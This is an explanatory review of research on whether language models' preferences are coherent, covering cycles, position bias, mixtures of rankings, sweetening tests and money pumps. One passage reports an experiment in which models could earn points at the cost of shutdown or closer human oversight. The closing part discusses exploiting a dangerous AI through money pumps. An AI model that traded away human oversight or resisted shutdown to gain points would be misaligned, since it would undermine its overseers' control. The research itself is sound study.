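1. Ask about a pair several times (usually ten), with the model's sampling randomness switched on, then swap the order of the options and ask again.
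2. Pool the answers from both orders to estimate the probability that the model picks x over y.
3. Fit a random utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome x as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x).
4. Test the fitted utilities on pairs left out of the fitting, and count cycles among the choices.

In the fitted model, the probability of picking x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

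where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this one allows some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others.

Researchers swap the order because many models have a position bias, a tendency to pick whichever option comes first or whichever comes second. A model that always answers "A" picks x when x comes first and y when y does. Pooling the answers from both orders gives an even split between x and y. If researchers ask about each pair only once, in a random order, the same model's choices look random.

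A model that chose between each pair of options by coin toss would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of choices among three options are cycles. Against this baseline, Mazeika and colleagues found that the rate of cycles fell steeply as models got larger, to below 1 per cent for the largest.

But the cycle rate depends on decisiveness as well as consistency. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking A, B, C, but picks the higher-ranked option in each pair only 90 per cent of the time. Its answers form a cycle 9 per cent of the time. If it picks the higher-ranked option 99 per cent of the time, with the same ranking, the cycle rate drops to 1 per cent. A falling cycle rate may therefore mean only that larger models follow their rankings with less noise.

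### Telling noise from a structured violation

A stricter condition, strong stochastic transitivity, helps to separate the two. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. These patterns, with invented numbers, show the difference:

| Pattern | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
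| Noise around one ranking | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Violation without a majority cycle | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| Majority cycle | 70% | 70% | 30% |

The top row shows what the Bradley–Terry model predicts if A, B and C are equally spaced. Single answers still form a loop about 15 per cent of the time, but repeating the questions makes the ranking clearer. In the other rows, A's lead over C should be larger than its lead over B, but it is smaller or negative, and repeating the questions only confirms this.

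Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models for such violations. The models compared 50 items at a time on each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each pair appeared in both orders and under four wordings, with random labels. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than noise around a single ranking could explain. They remained significant when the researchers analyzed one wording and one order at a time, so position bias doesn't account for them.

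Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the answers, whatever the noise. But their test assumes that every item is equally noisy, while Mazeika and colleagues' model lets the noise vary between items. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The model then picks A over B 92 per cent of the time, B over C 63 per cent and A over C only 74 per cent. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from a single ranking.

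But unequal noise can't produce a majority cycle, and the study found at least one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tended to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues prefer the explanation that a model contains several rankings and draws one each time it answers. Three annotators with consistent rankings can produce a majority cycle in the same way. A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out answers better than a single ranking. On the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

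Some of these rankings may be different ways of guessing rather than rival sets of values, since OLMo 3 7B also needed 4.9 rankings to compare city populations, where there is a right answer. Mixtures of rankings also can't explain all the violations. Gemma 3 12B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, yet the violations appeared on those tasks too.

### Whether coherence rises with capability

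Wang and colleagues provide the best support for Mazeika and colleagues' trend. Their 20 models had to start on whichever task they chose. In one experiment, the models picked which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 based mostly on real Quora questions. More capable models produced fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate. Six other measures, including the model's release date, gave correlations from −0.64 to −0.82. More capable models also had stronger preferences.

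Position bias complicates this result, because Wang and colleagues showed each model each pair only once and counted cycles in the raw answers. The bias was large in some models. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, favoured the first option by odds of 257 to 1 when choosing between work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of occupational tasks. Models that reason before answering had much less position bias on average, and they also tend to be more capable.

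Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the models that favoured one position at least 76 per cent of the time:

| Data | Models left | Correlation with capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Quora questions, by rank | 14 | −0.43 | 0.13 |
| GDPval tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

After filtering, the trend on Quora questions mostly remains, though it is no longer significant when the researchers compare ranks. The trend on GDPval largely disappears. Wang and colleagues still prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model whose choices form a cycle is incoherent whatever the cause. Their preference is reasonable if the aim is to describe what the model will do. But the filtered figures test the coherence argument better, because a model that merely stops favouring the first option has not become more consistent in its values.

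Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found no such trend when they varied the outcomes. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had an AI model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. After checking the results, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They then had models choose between every step and each of 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. A model should pick a stronger version over a given alternative at least as often as a weaker one. A ladder passes against that alternative if the model's rate of picking the ladder's statement never falls from one step to the next stronger one.

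On average, only 59.5 per cent of these comparisons passed. The models weren't confused about which steps were better, since they picked the higher step about 97 per cent of the time when they compared two steps directly. These are the pass rates for models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
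| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model did best in both columns. The small Llama 3.1 8B (60.0 per cent) slightly outscored the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised most models' scores but lowered GLM-4.5's. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the outputs of larger ones may make them more coherent, which would also make it hard to isolate the effect of size.

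The test is strict, because one extra answer for the alternative, out of 20, can make a whole ladder fail. The closest curve that never falls still accounted for about 93 per cent of the variation in the models' choices. The test is also lenient in that a flat line passes. The average curve for Claude Opus 4.6 was notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect indifference to how much of a good thing was on offer. Even so, the results show that a low cycle rate on a fixed list of outcomes doesn't guarantee consistent choices when the list changes.

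### Rankings that appear only after pooling

Pooling answers removes position bias, but it can also create a ranking that the model never follows. Suppose a model compares the same three principles in two different sets of examples:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Set 2 | 30% | 30% | 90% |
| Average | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each set contains a majority cycle, and the two cycles run in opposite directions. The average gives the tidy ranking A, B, C.

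Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found something close to this in real models. They gave five models pairs of short stories, each about a violation of a different moral principle, such as loyalty or sanctity, and asked which was worse. Each model faced 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's distribution over its first word or symbol, using a method that Song and colleagues had developed in earlier work on transitivity in Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. That rules out sampling noise as an explanation for violations. These are the results for all 60 sets:

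| What the test requires | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking that the model follows at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking that it follows at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
| Some mixture of rankings that reproduces every probability | 13 |

Under the mixture test, the probabilities of the choices "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A" can't add up to more than 200 per cent, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of them. In the invented Set 1 they add up to 250 per cent, so Set 1 fails the test. Chawla and colleagues asked the easier question of whether a mixture predicts choices better than a single ranking does, so the two studies can both be right.

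Swapping the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. But when Wasson and colleagues averaged all 12 sets for each model, four of the five models passed both the half-the-time test and the mixture test, with almost identical rankings. Gemini had failed the mixture test on every individual set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets' rankings.

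A model might reasonably rank principles differently when the violations are more severe, so some variation between sets is not a fault. It is harder to defend a ranking that changes with the order of the stories. The models also answered without reasoning first, which may have made them less consistent than they would be in practice. The finding still matters for the low cycle rates in other studies, because Mazeika and colleagues also combined both orders before looking for cycles.

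Prices offer another way to test whether a model's answers fit a single set of values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a customer to six models and asked what that person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $300, and up to $520 for another listed at $350. The first flight is then worth $100 more than its price to the traveller and the second $170 more, so the second flight's price could rise by $70 before the traveller stopped preferring it. If the model gives a very different figure when asked directly how far the price could rise, no single set of dollar values fits its answers.

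Ford and colleagues found large disagreements of this kind, and averaging over repeated questions didn't remove them. Answers differed more between the two ways of asking than between different chains of the same kind of question. This result concerns a model's estimates of someone else's preferences, and it depends on assuming that a dollar is always worth the same to the customer. But it is relevant to shopping and booking agents, because several of them fit a single utility function to answers like these and then act on it. A model can rank all the flights consistently and still get the trade-off between price and comfort wrong.

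### Utilities that predict choices but not effort

A fitted utility function may describe how a model answers a certain kind of question without describing what it tries to achieve. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to the models' choices about outcomes, such as how many lives of a given nationality to save, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

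Other AI models judged pairs of finished pieces without knowing what was at stake. These are the average win rates, leaving out ties:

| Comparison | Win rate of the first condition |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

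Asking the models to try harder improved their work, so they had room to do better and the judges could see the difference. What the sponsor promised to fund made almost no difference unless it was plainly harmful. This exception shows that the models didn't simply ignore the promised outcomes, although developers probably train models to avoid helping harmful causes.

This is good evidence against treating fitted utilities as goals that a model pursues wherever it can, though they may still influence what it does. A conscientious employee might prefer one charity to another and still write equally well for both, and developers have reasons to train models to do the same. The utilities also carry over to other choices. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent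 of the time.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) looked for trade-offs instead. The models they tested played a game in which choosing 3 earned the most points but brought a penalty, such as shutdown or closer human oversight, whose intensity ranged from 0 to 10. In another version, choosing 2 earned the model free time. A model that cares about both points and the consequence should switch its choice at some intensity. Of 48 combinations of model and consequence, only 5 clearly showed this pattern, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

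Mikaelson and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack unified preferences. But the models' instructions gave them the goal of maximising points, and a model that always puts points first has a complete and transitive ranking. The erratic switching observed in 22 combinations is stronger evidence of incoherence than the missing trade-offs are.

### What forced choices hide

None of these experiments establishes completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measured it by how confidently a model favoured one option, averaged over many pairs, and found that larger models were more decisive. They describe this measure only as a proxy. It can mislead, because a model that is indifferent between all options scores zero even though its preferences are complete, and a model with many gaps in its preferences scores highly if it settles them all by some fixed habit.

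Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. If someone ranks four items a, b, c, d, that ranking doesn't determine whether they would prefer a and d or b and c. The models nearly always picked the bundle with the best single item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They usually didn't mention that they were making an assumption. They filled the gap in the person's ranking with a rule the person never gave them, and choices made by such a rule look complete and transitive.

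The accuracy of fitted utilities limits how often a model can have gaps where it picks at random. If a model picked at random on a fraction g of pairs, no utility function could predict those choices more than half the time, so the function's overall accuracy would be at most 1 − g/2. An accuracy of 94.4 per cent therefore means that Zhou and Ackerman's models picked at random on at most about 11 per cent of pairs. It does not limit gaps where a model chooses by habit.

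The results of letting models decline to choose depend heavily on what they can say instead. The models that Mahajan and colleagues tested answered "equal preference" or "depends" between 48 and 100 per cent of the time when they compared values in the abstract. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) asked models to choose between two patients and gave them the option of flipping a coin. The models almost never took that option, and they were undecided much less often than people were. In Hosseini and colleagues' study, being able to answer that there was insufficient information helped Gemini 2.5 Pro recognise some pairs that the ranking left open, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet also gave that answer when the correct one followed from what it had been told.

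A neutral answer doesn't establish a gap in a model's preferences either, since the model may be indifferent. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference from conflict, where competing priorities favour different options. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang points out that experiments on language models assume that a model either prefers one option or is indifferent, so they could not have shown that it finds two options incommensurable.

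### A sweetening test for language models

The sweetening test could separate the two, and researchers could run it with the methods they already use:

1. Find two options, A and B, between which the model splits roughly evenly once both orders are pooled.
2. Write a slightly better version, A+, and confirm that the model picks it over A nearly every time.
3. Compare A+ with B, again in both orders and with sampling randomness on.
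4. Repeat with larger improvements, and with improvements to B.

An indifferent model should clearly favour A+, while a model with a preferential gap should keep splitting its choices between A+ and B until the improvement is large enough. As with human annotators, the researchers would also need to check that the model detects the improvement when B is present.

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car. It answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It picked the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that models express indifference by always picking A, and they support this by showing that utility functions fit better when such answers are counted as an even split between the two options.

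The example fits a preferential gap as well as it fits indifference, because the money was more than tripled, and an increase that large would settle most people's hard choices too. Sums of $3,100 and $3,500 would be informative, because an agent with complete and transitive preferences that wants more money can be indifferent between the car and only one exact sum. If GPT-4o had kept answering "A" in both orders at $3,000, $3,100 and $3,500, indifference could have explained at most one of those results.

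Ajayi and colleagues' ladders are even closer to what the test needs, because the models recognise each step as an improvement. But the researchers switched off sampling randomness, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time even if it has no real preference. Their main measure also treats every dip as incoherence. If a model has a gap between a ladder and an outside statement, it might settle each comparison by some quirk of wording, and so pick the fourth step over the statement but not the fifth. In a forced choice this looks like intransitivity, but the underlying fault, if it is one, would be incompleteness.

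### Whether a cycle exposes an agent to loss

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models can't avoid cycles altogether. A language model produces text according to how likely each continuation is. Choosing the most likely answer is different from choosing the option with the highest expected value, and it can produce inconsistent answers even when the model's probabilities are consistent. In one of his examples, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether A is true, 0.4 when asked about B, and 0.8 when asked about "A or B". If it always gives the more likely answer, it says that A is false, that B is false, and that at least one of them is true.

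A model's choices also form a cycle if it gives equal probability to each of the three annotators' rankings and always gives the likelier answer. If it samples its answers instead, its choices will sometimes form a cycle by chance.

Goldstein's conclusion that models are guaranteed to be open to money pumps assumes that an ideally rational model's probabilities reflect what sentences mean and leave some uncertainty about which option is better. The second assumption matters a great deal when the model always gives the likelier answer. Such a model would answer consistently if it gave one of the three rankings a probability of 60 per cent.

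Goldstein also recognises that the argument applies mainly to a model that answers each question in a separate conversation, a limit that matters more in practice. Within one conversation, the model can use its earlier choices to keep later ones consistent. He therefore distinguishes the model from the agent that exists during a single conversation, and thinks the agent has a better claim to rationality.

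Nearly all the experiments on cycles used separate conversations, the setting in which a model is most vulnerable to exploitation. They also left out the other parts of a money pump, since none asked a model to pay for a swap, offered it a planned series of trades or let it refuse.

However, if an agent considers each offer without regard to earlier ones, a trader can exploit its random mistakes. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and will pay a dollar to exchange B for A nine times out of ten, but mistakenly accepts B for A one time in ten. Its usual choices contain no cycle. The trader can repeat the bad offer until the agent accepts, which takes ten attempts on average, and then sell A back for a dollar. The trader loses nothing when the agent refuses, so it can repeat these trades indefinitely. A lower error rate would only slow the agent's losses, but a record of past trades or a limit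 on repeated offers would stop them.

Position bias creates a simpler risk that doesn't require cyclic preferences. A seller who knows that a purchasing agent favours the first option can list an inferior product first.

Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from a dangerous AI system. That would work best against a system that forgets each trade immediately. But developers who want agents to finish long tasks have good reason to let them keep a record of their actions, and an agent with such a record could notice that it had bought the same thing twice.
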